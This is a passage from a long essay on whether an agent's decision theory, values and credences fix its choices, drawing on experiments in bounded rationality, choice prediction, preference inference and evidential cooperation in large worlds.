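Final choices can't show how a student searched. In a second experiment, with 76 students, Caplin and colleagues recorded every change of selection over two minutes. The computer counted whichever sum the student had selected at a randomly chosen moment, so students had a reason to stay on the best sum they had found so far. In about 90 per cent of rounds, students never switched to a sum worth less than one they had selected before. This suggests that they worked out the sums one at a time, rather than misjudging all of them at once.

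The students also tended to stop once they found a sum above a certain level. Caplin and colleagues estimated this level at $9.54 for lists of 10 simpler sums and $15.54 for lists of 40. For harder sums, the levels were $6.36 and $10.84. A fixed level for each kind of list correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue with simpler sums and 78 per cent with harder ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

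Fifty-three per cent of the students tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best sum if it was far down. Someone who works down the screen and stops at the first sum of at least $15 will take a $16 sum on line 3 and never reach a $25 sum on line 35. If the two sums change places, the same person takes the $25. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that people were good at picking the best of the items they saw but looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

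A defender of the wide claim can answer that the students were maximising expected utility once we count the effort of searching. Caplin and colleagues calculate that such a student should stop as soon as the expected gain from examining one more sum is less than the dollar value she puts on the effort of examining it. In their experiment, a student whose best sum so far is worth r dollars can expect to gain about 4e^(−r/4) dollars from examining another. If she values the effort at 25 cents, she should stop once she finds a sum worth about $11.10. If she values it at 50 cents, she should stop at about $8.30. Harder sums take more effort, so students should settle for less when the sums are harder, and the students in the experiment did so.

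This calculation doesn't include the length of the list, but the students' aspiration levels rose steeply as the list got longer. The calculation also implies that the levels should have fallen during each round of the second experiment, because later selections were less and less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found little sign of this. They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. If so, we can't work out a student's aspiration level from the student's values and the effort involved.

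Even a perfect searcher could check the sums in any order. They all look equally promising before the search, so starting with any of them has the same expected utility. How the agent breaks this tie can have large consequences, such as whether it ends up with $25 or $16.

### The best program for a machine

In artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian tried to recover a definite standard by changing what the agent optimises. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Asking for the best way of thinking about each move doesn't solve the problem either, because finding it can be harder than finding the move. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore ask which *program* does best on a given machine:

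l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

"Argmax" means the program for which V is highest. M is the machine, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility of the outcomes when the machine runs the program in those environments. An agent that runs l* is *bounded-optimal*. Such a program always exists if the machine's memory is finite, because the machine can then run only finitely many programs.

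In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for choosing an act. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an act worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields one worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it falls, the agent performs the best act it has found, or gets nothing if it has found none.

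| Program | Deadline at 3 seconds | At 6 seconds | At 8 seconds | Average over all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First procedure, then second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second procedure only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third procedure only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

No program averages more than 0.25, so the first two programs in the table are both bounded-optimal, but they act differently if the deadline comes at 3 or 6 seconds. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure would average 0.455 by itself, more than any program that leaves it out. If the deadline always came at 8 seconds, the third procedure would be best even on the slow machine. Which program is best therefore depends on the machine and the set of environments, and several programs may tie for best even when both are fixed.

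Two features of the definition limit its support for the wide claim. The utility function belongs to whoever is judging the agent, and is in Russell and Subramanian's words "external to the agent". A bounded-optimal mail sorter needn't represent any values or credences. The definition is also very hard to apply outside simple cases. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them is the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian could not identify it.

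### Charging for thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapted this idea to people. For a single decision, they look for the best *heuristic*, meaning a short method of reaching an answer:

h* = argmax ( E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] ), over all heuristics h that brain B can carry out

E is the expected value, given the person's starting state, brain and environment. The cost is what the person gives up by using time and mental resources on this decision instead of later ones.

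Suppose two agents are considering the bridge ticket, which costs 40 and pays 100 if the bridge is on time. Both have the same thick file of engineering records, which implies that the bridge will be late, but neither has worked this out, and each has a credence of 0.5 that it will be on time. Buying the ticket without reading the file has an expected gain of 10. Working through the file first would tell an agent whether to buy, so it expects to gain 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 30 before paying for the work. If the work costs an agent 5, reading has an expected gain of 25, so the agent reads the file and refuses the ticket. If the work costs 25, reading has an expected gain of only 5, so the agent buys the ticket without reading the file.

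The two agents have the same theory, attitude to money, records and starting credence. A defender could say that an agent that dislikes paperwork has different values, and sometimes that is right. But reading the records could also be a greater burden for one agent because it takes five times as long to read them, or because it has a more urgent decision waiting.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have already mostly solved this equation, though only roughly. They don't suppose that people solve it themselves. They present it as a tool for building psychological models, and if a model's predictions fail, the researcher can revise the assumed mental operations and costs. This is a reasonable way to learn about the mind, but it raises the same worry as redescribing outcomes. The assumed costs need support from other evidence, such as how long people take or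 how much they can remember.

*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) measured how much people plan by charging them for each click that revealed the reward of a possible future state. The price was high for some participants and low for others, and the rewards varied either widely or only a little. A resource-rational planner should click most when the price is low and the rewards vary widely.

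*What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) reports two experiments on how people's planning changes with practice. Some tasks favoured planning far ahead and others favoured looking only at the nearest steps. In both kinds, participants used suitable strategies more often over time. Their estimated resource-rationality also rose in both experiments (p < 0.01). This supports the idea that people adapt how they think to the effort it takes and the benefits it brings, but it also means that they had not fully adapted at the start. Two people with the same goals could therefore plan differently if one was on their first trial and the other on their thirtieth.

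It is harder to show that people directly weigh the time and computation a decision takes. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) found support for a model in which people split a task into parts to save planning effort. But a rule that needs much less computation made very similar predictions. It picks as subgoals the places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. If people follow this rule, the resource-rational model may summarise their choices well without describing how they make them.

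### Deciding how to decide

In 1967 Savage noted that expected utility theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox. The apparent paradox is a regress. If finding the best act takes effort, then finding the best way to look for it presumably does too, and so on.

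Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers an agent that can either take $100 or bet on a 500-digit number, getting nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, both options are worth $100 on average. A reliable primality test would let the agent choose the larger amount, raising the average to $150, so the test is worth up to $50.

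Now suppose the agent doesn't know what the test will cost, and thinks $10 and $90 equally likely. The average is $50, so running the test is no better than skipping it. An adviser offers to reveal the cost for $5. If the test costs $10, the agent runs it and expects $140. If it costs $90, the agent skips it and expects $100. The average is $120, or $115 after paying the adviser, compared with $100 for either running the test blindly or skipping it. The agent may then wonder whether the adviser is reliable, and whether it's worth paying to find out.

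Lipman answers by putting every level into one model. The model starts with the set of acts, then adds all the ways of thinking about which act to choose, all the ways of thinking about those, and so on. Each level also includes what the agent is unsure about. An infinite sequence of levels numbered one, two, three and so on is generally not enough, because a procedure that uses one calculation from every level belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore extends the levels into the transfinite numbers, which continue counting past an infinite sequence. He proves that if there is some limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can draw on, the process eventually reaches a *fixed point*, where another level would add nothing new.

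At the fixed point, the model includes every way the agent could improve its view of its options, and how the agent sees each of those ways. Lipman argues that we can then assume the agent picks whatever looks best to it, since nothing else could explain its choice. Only the person building the model, not the agent, has to work through the levels.

This removes the logical objection but doesn't help much with prediction. The proof shows that a suitable model exists but doesn't provide a way to build it, and it takes the agent's first impressions as given. Lipman points out that these impressions can depend on how a problem is laid out. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice that the first strategy is always worse than the second, but may not notice that it is worse than a strategy on row 20,000. The wide claim is true of Lipman's agents only if "credences" includes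 these impressions, some of which are about logical impossibilities, such as a particular composite number being prime.

Real agents stop the regress more simply, by starting with a procedure they never chose. The person who tested divisors from 2 upwards was probably following a method learned at school. They could have looked for a better one, but they would have needed some method for doing that.

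### Where the extra inputs belong

The factorisation and the unread file show that theory, values and starting credences don't fix the decisions of an agent with limited time and computing power. If an agent runs the best program for its machine and set of environments, then its utility function, the machine, the environments and any penalty for computation determine how it will act, except where several programs tie. The students who aimed higher on longer lists apparently weren't running a best program, so this longer version of the claim doesn't cover them.

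The machine belongs to neither the agent's theory nor its values, because two agents can rank options by the same rule and care about the same things while one calculates twice as fast. The machine could count as part of the "given situation", and Simon allowed that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. But then two people offered the same ticket at the same booth would hardly ever be in the same situation, because their machines would differ.

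How much an agent loses by thinking depends partly on its values. If someone finds long division unpleasant, that dislike belongs in their utility function. Lieder and Griffiths have in mind a different loss, the value of what else the agent could do with its time. This loss depends on the agent's values, but also on its speed and the other decisions it faces, so two agents with identical values can lose different amounts by doing the same calculation.

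The set of environments looks most like something the wide claim already includes, because it comes with probabilities. If an agent chooses its own program, these probabilities are its credences. But in most cases a designer, evolution or years of practice has selected the program, and the probabilities describe the conditions in which that happened. Suppose one ticket buyer learned the trade in a city with honest inspectors and habitually buys after any favourable report. Another learned it in a city where inspectors took bribes and habitually ignores such reports. If both move to a third city and read the same statistics on its inspectors, they may agree on exactly how far to trust a report and still, out of habit, do opposite things when they have ten seconds left to buy a ticket.

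## Checking the model against recorded choices

The earlier sections each considered one missing ingredient. Another way to examine the wide claim is to fit the whole model to some of a person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest.

Suppose a person takes a sure 20 over an even chance of 50, but takes the even chance of 50 over a sure 15. Assume that this person maximises expected utility, believes the stated chances, and has a utility function of the form u(x) = x^a, where a is a number to estimate. The first choice requires 20^a to be more than half of 50^a, so a must be below 0.76. The second requires a to be above 0.58. The person then chooses between a sure 30 and a 75 per cent chance of 50. The gamble has the higher expected utility for any a above 0.56, so every value that fits the first two choices gives the same prediction, that the person will take the gamble.

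If the person takes the sure 30, some part of the model is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption that they maximize expected utility. The utility function may have another shape. Without the power formula, we know only that the person values 20 more than half as much as 50, and 15 less than half as much, so we can't predict the choice about 30. The person may also doubt the stated chances. Or they may have made a mistake, and might take the gamble if asked again.

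### Asking the same question again

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, then repeated the questions on a separate occasion. They fitted expected utility and several more general theories to the answers. A more general theory always fits at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so they used statistical tests that allow for this. For many people, several of the more general theories did not fit significantly better than expected utility.

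People often answer the same question differently the second time, which makes such comparisons harder. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, looked into why. They had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between lotteries that paid out on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, ten questions came up four times each, scattered over 40 rounds, and the students weren't told about the repeats. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this beforehand. Only one randomly drawn round from the two parts counted for payment, so students couldn't collect several prizes by varying their answers.

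| Type of question | Example: payoffs on the four faces | Students who switched, repeats far apart | Students who switched, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery never pays less | 98 always, or 103 always | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better | 12, 14, 16, 96, or 85 always | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 10, 10, 90, 90, or 32, 45, 45, 56 | 90% | 70% |

The percentages count students who switched on at least one question of that type. On any single hard question, between a third and a half of the students switched. Low stakes don't seem to explain the switching. The payoffs in the table are in tokens worth 5 cents, but when Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology the hard question from the table three times in a row, with ten times the money, half of them still switched. People also switched on questions without lotteries. When choosing between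 payments on different dates, 34 per cent of 47 students switched, and 42 per cent of 57 switched when dividing money among themselves and two others.

One explanation is that people have stable utilities and make errors. In a widely used model of this, a person choosing between p and q keeps a running balance of noisy evidence:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t)

X is the balance in favour of p at time t, α is a positive constant, and ε is random noise. The person chooses p when X rises above a threshold b, or q when X falls below −b. On average X drifts towards the better option, but noise can push it over the wrong threshold first, especially if the two utilities are close.

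Another explanation is that the utilities themselves vary. In a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, an agent always maximises expected utility, but its utility function is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The draw represents changes in mood, information or company.

People may also mix their answers on purpose. In the earlier example, a person could say only that a weekly hour of free time is worth between 0.8 and 2 thousand a year. For that person, job X could turn out to be worse than job Y by as much as 10 thousand, and job Y could turn out to be worse than job X by as much as 8 thousand. Flipping a coin makes the expected loss 5 thousand at one end of the range and 4 thousand at the other, so someone who wants to keep the largest possible expected loss small should flip the coin rather than pick either job outright.

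Agranov and Ortoleva think that most of their students mixed on purpose. Moods and tastes should hardly change between one screen and the next, and a student who has just weighed up a question has no reason to start again. The students apparently didn't, since when a hard question was repeated in a row, their median time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the others, about what it took to move the mouse. Yet, leaving aside students who ever switched on a question where one lottery never paid less than the other, 61 per cent switched both when the repeats were far apart and when they came in a row. Another 23 per cent switched only when the repeats were far apart, as the other two explanations predict, and 6 per cent never switched. In a later questionnaire, 79 per cent of those who had switched in a row gave reasons for doing it deliberately, usually to spread their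 risk. Of all the students, 29 per cent had at some point paid a token to let the computer flip a coin for them.

The size of the payoffs also counts against explaining the switching as simple error. Few students switched between a sure 17 tokens and a lottery paying 17 or 18, even though the averages differed by only half a token. Many more switched on a hard question where the averages differed by more than 7. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the experiment with similar results. They found that people switched more when salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the most extreme payoffs, favored different options, and that the difficulty of the task did not explain the switching.

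This evidence depends on the assumption that a person's utility function doesn't change from one second to the next. If it can, the model with random utilities also fits the switching on questions repeated in a row, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. It still wouldn't fit the students who paid for a coin flip between two lotteries. The flip's expected utility is halfway between those of the two lotteries, so it is never higher than the better lottery's, and an expected utility maximiser gains nothing by flipping.

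The explanations affect the wide claim differently. If people make errors, their theory, values and credences fix what they should choose but only influence what they do choose. If their utilities vary, the claim can hold at each moment, but a utility function fitted to this morning's choices may not apply this afternoon. If they mix on purpose, they would have to follow some theory other than expected utility, and their theory, values and credences may fix how often they pick each lottery, while something else determines which one they pick this time.

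### Predicting what most people choose

Researchers can partly get around this switching by predicting the share of people who will choose each option. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) does this for 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. That is more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. The problems come from a collection of 13,006. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), 14,711 online workers each answered 20 of those problems five times, making over a million decisions.

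Peterson and colleagues turned each theory into a neural network whose structure obeyed the theory's rules. The network for expected utility, for example, could learn any utility function but had to multiply utilities by the stated probabilities and add the results. A theory therefore couldn't score badly just because someone had picked a poor formula for its curves. They trained each network on about nine tenths of the problems and tested it on the rest. One measure of success was how often a model correctly predicted which gamble the majority would choose:

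| Model | What it allows | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | also any distortion of the probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | two utility functions and two distortions, blended to suit the problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | anything, including effects of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.81% |

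In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argue that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

Expected utility predicts the majority's choice in four problems out of five, and a network free to learn almost anything gets only about one more problem right in every 30. But this measure is lenient, because it counts a prediction of 51 per cent as correct even if 95 per cent of people chose that gamble. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the squared error in the predicted shares. On that measure, the largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. This is a problem for any theory that scores each option separately and picks the highest. Salience theory also makes a gamble's value depend on the alternative,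 though Peterson and colleagues found that several existing theories with this kind of dependence did no better than prospect theory on their data.

Computers can also search for theories with less human guidance. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), an automated search over formulas on the same dataset rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicts 82.4 per cent of majority choices. The best-performing formula it found is more complicated and compares the two gambles asymmetrically, using only each one's advantage over the other.

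### Different data, different winners

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to predict people's choices. Contestants could train their models on 210 problems, then had to predict the choices in 60 new ones. The organisers published the results for those 60 only after the deadline. Across all 270 problems, 926 people made 694,500 decisions. Some problems hid the probabilities. After the first five choices on each problem, people saw what both options had paid.

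The organisers scored each model by its *equivalent number of observations*. A score of 10 means the model predicts a new person's behaviour about as well as the average behaviour of ten other people facing the same problem does. The winner, which combined machine learning with psychological theory, scored 23.7. A purely psychological model came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth out of 20.

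The best entries were built on BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), a model that assumes people respond mainly to the average payoffs and to the probability of getting less than the other option would have paid. It doesn't assume that people understand and believe the description of the gamble. On problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, where classical theories should do best, BEAST scored 15.2, while a version of prospect theory that allows for random variation scored 7.2.

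In a test of the wide claim, an experimenter who prints "25 per cent" on the screen fixes the probability of the prize but not necessarily the person's credence in winning it. If people only half-trust the screen, a researcher who models their credences as equal to the stated chances may attribute the effects of that doubt to their values or their decision theory.

BEAST's victory did not carry over to other data. Plonsky and colleagues measured a model's *completeness*, which is how far it gets from random guessing (0 per cent) towards a perfect prediction of the true shares (100 per cent):

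completeness = (error of guessing − error of model) / (error of guessing − unavoidable error)

The unavoidable error arises because any experiment samples only some people. Without refitting, BEAST reached 88.9 per cent on the competition data and 65.8 per cent on the large online dataset. On a third collection, which pooled 15 sets of experiments with simpler gambles and no feedback, it reached only 36 per cent, while a version of prospect theory reached 93.8 per cent. The competition data and the third collection therefore support opposite conclusions about which theory people follow.

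A machine-learning program did well on all three collections when it was given BEAST's predictions, the features of each problem and the psychological ideas behind BEAST. This hybrid reached 94.8 per cent on the third collection, where BEAST alone had done badly. BEAST had put the problems in roughly the right order but got the shares wrong, and the program could correct the shares. The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that behavioural theory can improve predictions even when the theory fails by itself.

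Some questions appeared in more than one of the 15 sets. For these, Plonsky and colleagues compared predictions based on other people's answers to the same question in another set with predictions from the hybrid, trained on all the other sets. The hybrid's squared error was 10 per cent lower. Part of the advantage is that a model smooths out chance variation in small samples. But the settings also seem to matter. Models trained on the large online dataset transfer poorly to laboratory data, and online workers split more evenly even when one gamble was plainly better, perhaps because some of them were guessing.

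Even a completeness of 100 per cent would leave the wide claim largely untested, because that claim concerns the decisions of particular agents. If half the population always takes the safe gamble and half always takes the risky one, the shares are the same as if everyone flips a coin. A model can predict those shares perfectly in both cases without predicting what any one person will do. Peterson and colleagues did adjust their mixture model to individuals, and its average squared error on new choices was slightly lower than that of prospect theory (0.058 compared with 0.063).

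A model can also predict people's behaviour even if its builders designed no part of it as a utility function. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it still worked when the experimenters changed the cover story or the structure of a task. Its success doesn't directly support the division of agents into decision theory, values and credences, but it doesn't refute the division either, because Centaur might have learned something equivalent.

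### Do the fitted curves measure attitudes to risk?

A model can fit a person's choices well even if researchers are wrong about what it measures. When they fit prospect theory to someone's choices, they usually read the resulting curves as that person's attitude to gains, losses and chances. Ryan Oprea challenged this reading in a 2024 paper, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*.

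Oprea described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes with money in them. Suppose ten boxes hold 25 dollars each and the rest are empty. In the lottery, the participant receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In what Oprea called a *mirror* of the lottery, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, which is 2.50 dollars. The mirror involves no risk, so anyone who prefers more money to less should value it at exactly 2.50 dollars. But participants valued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. They seemed to overweight small probabilities and to be averse to losses, even though mirrors involved no probabilities and no possible loss. People who showed a pattern strongly with mirrors also tended to show it strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had attributed to risk preferences comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option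 is worth.

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu published a criticism based on Oprea's own data. Many participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the typical valuation of a mirror was about right, while valuations of lotteries still showed the pattern that prospect theory predicts. They argue that mirrors and lotteries looked similar largely because confused participants treated mirrors as if they were lotteries.

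One could reply in Oprea's defence that people who misread the instructions are probably also the people who find the valuations hardest, so leaving them out removes the effect in dispute. That is a fair worry about the selection, but it doesn't explain why the people who did understand the mirrors valued lotteries differently from mirrors. Their behaviour looks like good evidence that risk has some effect of its own. It is still unsettled how much of the usual pattern comes from complexity.

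Either outcome is a problem for the wide claim. A person who prices a sure $2.50 at $4 is having trouble with the arithmetic, not expressing unusual values. If the same difficulty affects how they price lotteries, then a utility function fitted to those prices partly reflects how they handle difficult arithmetic, and it may stop predicting their choices once they have a calculator.

### Reading values off behaviour

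Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of recorded behaviour is enough by itself to separate what a person wants from how they go about getting it.

In this formalism, an agent has two parts. The *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The *planner* p is everything that leads from those wants to behaviour, including the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. Together they produce a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and has to work out p and R.

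Suppose a man wears a coat whenever it rains and never otherwise. All of these pairs produce exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for wearing a coat in rain and none in dry weather | Reward for doing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Does whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Wears a coat in rain and none in dry weather, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

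In the first row, the man wants to be comfortable and chooses actions that make him so. In the second, he wants to be uncomfortable but always chooses the wrong action for that goal. In the last, he wants nothing. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy, which can be proved in one line. So the policy alone can't rule out any reward function.

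Watching the man in more situations doesn't show which row of the table is right. If an observer knows that an agent is rational, new situations can reveal more about its rewards. But when the planner is unknown too, each new action fits every row equally well. This uncertainty makes it harder to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about assistants that don't know the true reward. Whatever such an assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that it can't rule out.

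Scientists usually deal with too many hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, and the second row of the table looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. By that measure the contrived pairs do very well:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that produces the man's policy. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so a program for the policy need only be slightly longer.
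2. Given the policy, a few more instructions produce the planner that ignores rewards. A few others produce a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair.
3. Given the true pair, two minus signs produce its opposite, a planner that seeks the worst and a reward function with every number reversed. This pair is about as short as the true one.

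Program length depends on the programming language, as it does in AIXI's prior, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express a minus sign, or a search for the highest number, in a short program.

They also conjecture that the true pair of planner and values is much longer to describe than the contrived ones. A description of a real person's planner would have to include details such as how far the last digits of a social security number shift the price they would pay for chocolates, and why the shift is smaller for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about what was rational in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible,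 but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it. If preferring short programs doesn't help us determine whether a man likes being dry or being wet, we can't rely on it to infer his values.

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as what people tend to want and roughly what counts as rational. These assumptions easily rule out the man who fails at being uncomfortable every day, but they help less in harder cases. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes while saying they want to stop may value smoking and be insincere, or value health and be weak-willed. Asking them again does not settle which, because their answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

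So someone testing the wide claim can't infer people's values from their choices alone, even in principle. They have to start with some view of how people's wants and actions connect, and the wide claim is itself such a view.

### The defence that the model is only a summary

Many economists would say they don't have to solve this problem. Gul and Pesendorfer, whose model with random utilities came up earlier, defended that position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, arguing that economics makes no claims about what happens in the brain. If the model only summarizes choices, then only choices can refute it, not findings about attention, effort or feelings.

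This defence applies easily to the man with the coat, because all three rows of the table predict the same behaviour. An economist can use the first row because it is the most convenient, without believing that it is true of the man.

Even with this defence, the model can be tested against evidence about choices, and that evidence is mixed. Expected utility summarises most people's choices between simple gambles compactly and fairly accurately, but better summaries exist. The value people seem to place on a gamble also depends on which gamble is shown next to it. Anyone summarising choices can add inputs, such as the order of a list or the wording of a price tag, whenever they improve the prediction, but a defender of the wide claim can't.

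Which row of the table is true also matters when someone wants to intervene. Suppose a friend could correct all of the man's errors of reasoning. The man will keep wearing his coat in the rain if the first row is true, but will start leaving it at home if the second is. People who call a choice a mistake, or try to give others what they really want, need to know which row is true, and they can't learn this from a summary of past choices.

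### Do agents divide into beliefs and values?

The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument includes the agent's beliefs, but the wide claim needs a finer division that separates credences from values. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, asked why an agent's preferences should divide in this way at all. The question matters in practice because people think of beliefs as right or wrong, and of values as more nearly the agent's own business. Dai's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an artificial intelligence that would correct humanity's mistaken beliefs while respecting its values. The proposal can work only if there is a fact about what counts as a belief and what counts as a value.

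Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that a probability function and a utility function can be replaced by two probability functions, and that these can be mixed until it is unclear which one represents beliefs. The trick works when an agent ranks pieces of news, as in Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory. Suppose someone cares whether a bridge opens late, on time or early:

| | Late | On time | Early |
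|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, first version | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Utility, first version | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Credence × utility | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credence, second version | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Utility, second version | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Credence × utility | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 1, so they form a probability function of their own. The second version's credences are the average of the first version's credences and these products. In both versions, the value of a piece of news is the sum of the products for the possibilities it leaves open, divided by the sum of those possibilities' credences. News that the bridge won't be late is worth 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in the first version and 0.75/0.625 = 1.2 in the second. The values differ, but the ranking of every possible piece of news is the same, from "early" at the top to "late" at the bottom.

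In the first version, the person thinks the bridge is twice as likely to open late as early, and strongly prefers that it open early. In the second, they think the two equally likely and have a weaker preference. A bet could distinguish the versions, but only if the prize is worth the same to the person whether the bridge opens early or late, which was not true of the café vouchers.

The discussion under Dai's post includes two suggestions about why people separate beliefs from values as they do. An agent that stores one probability function and one utility function has only half as much to update when evidence arrives. And if people start with similar beliefs and differ mostly in their values, one person can tell another their conclusions without going through all the evidence. These suggestions explain why the division would be useful, but don't show that people's minds actually contain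 it.

Other commenters doubted that they do, and argued about a dog that stops barking because it gets hurt whenever it barks. One said that the dog's values haven't changed, because it always disliked pain and has now learned that barking leads to it. Another replied that the simplest biological account is a weaker connection between barking and whatever used to trigger it. On that account, the dog has no separate belief about pain to combine with a dislike of it. The first commenter answered, as Gul and Pesendorfer do, that the model is justified by predicting behaviour, and that nobody expects to find a utility function by cutting open an animal. The critic's best response was that the shortcuts matter for prediction too, since a dog that barks within a fraction of a second can't have compared many options.

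The two accounts of the dog make different predictions. If the dog learned that barking causes pain, it should bark again as soon as it is convinced that the danger has passed. If a connection has weakened instead, the barking should return slowly, with practice. Some animals and some human habits may fit the first account, while others fit the second.

This argument is part of a larger disagreement over what forum members call *realism about rationality*, the idea that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligent thought. Realists expect rationality to be like momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation, while sceptics expect it to be more like evolutionary fitness. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but no biologist can write a simple formula that gives an animal's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its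 surroundings.

Human choices don't settle this, because a realist can say that people follow the theory only poorly. Realists and sceptics both accept that describing a neighbour by her beliefs and goals predicts much of what she does from day to day. A realist would also expect there to be a fact about what a far more intelligent agent with the same beliefs and goals would do. A sceptic would say that her beliefs and goals are only a rough description of something messier, and that there may be no single way to make her more intelligent while keeping them the same.

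## Judging whether two agents will decide alike

Some decisions require an agent to judge whether a stranger it will never observe will choose as it does. The agent may know only that the stranger follows the same decision theory and cares about different things. This is harder than predicting what a neighbour will do, because her beliefs and goals are a fair guide and anyone who relies on them can watch her and correct their mistakes.

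### Cooperation without contact

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent therefore defects. An evidential agent playing an exact copy of itself cooperates, because its own cooperation shows that the copy cooperates too. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation *superrationality*.

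People hardly ever meet near-copies of themselves, so the case can look like a curiosity. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), argued that it matters a great deal if the universe is large enough. The argument now goes by the name *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can see, and other civilisations probably live in it. As *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains, even a traveller who left now at the speed of light would never reach most of it.
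2. Some agents out there care about what happens elsewhere, including here, and some of them make decisions much as we do.
3. If an agent here gives weight to their values, that is evidence that they give weight to its values where they are.
4. Each agent can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to its own.
5. So an agent does better by its own values if it pursues a compromise among all of their values.

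The compromise doesn't require agents to send messages to or simulate each other, and it covers only what an agent can do locally for others. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, give the example of distant agents who want green triangles to exist here because they find them funny. We could make the triangles, but if those agents wanted to eat ice cream themselves, we couldn't help them.

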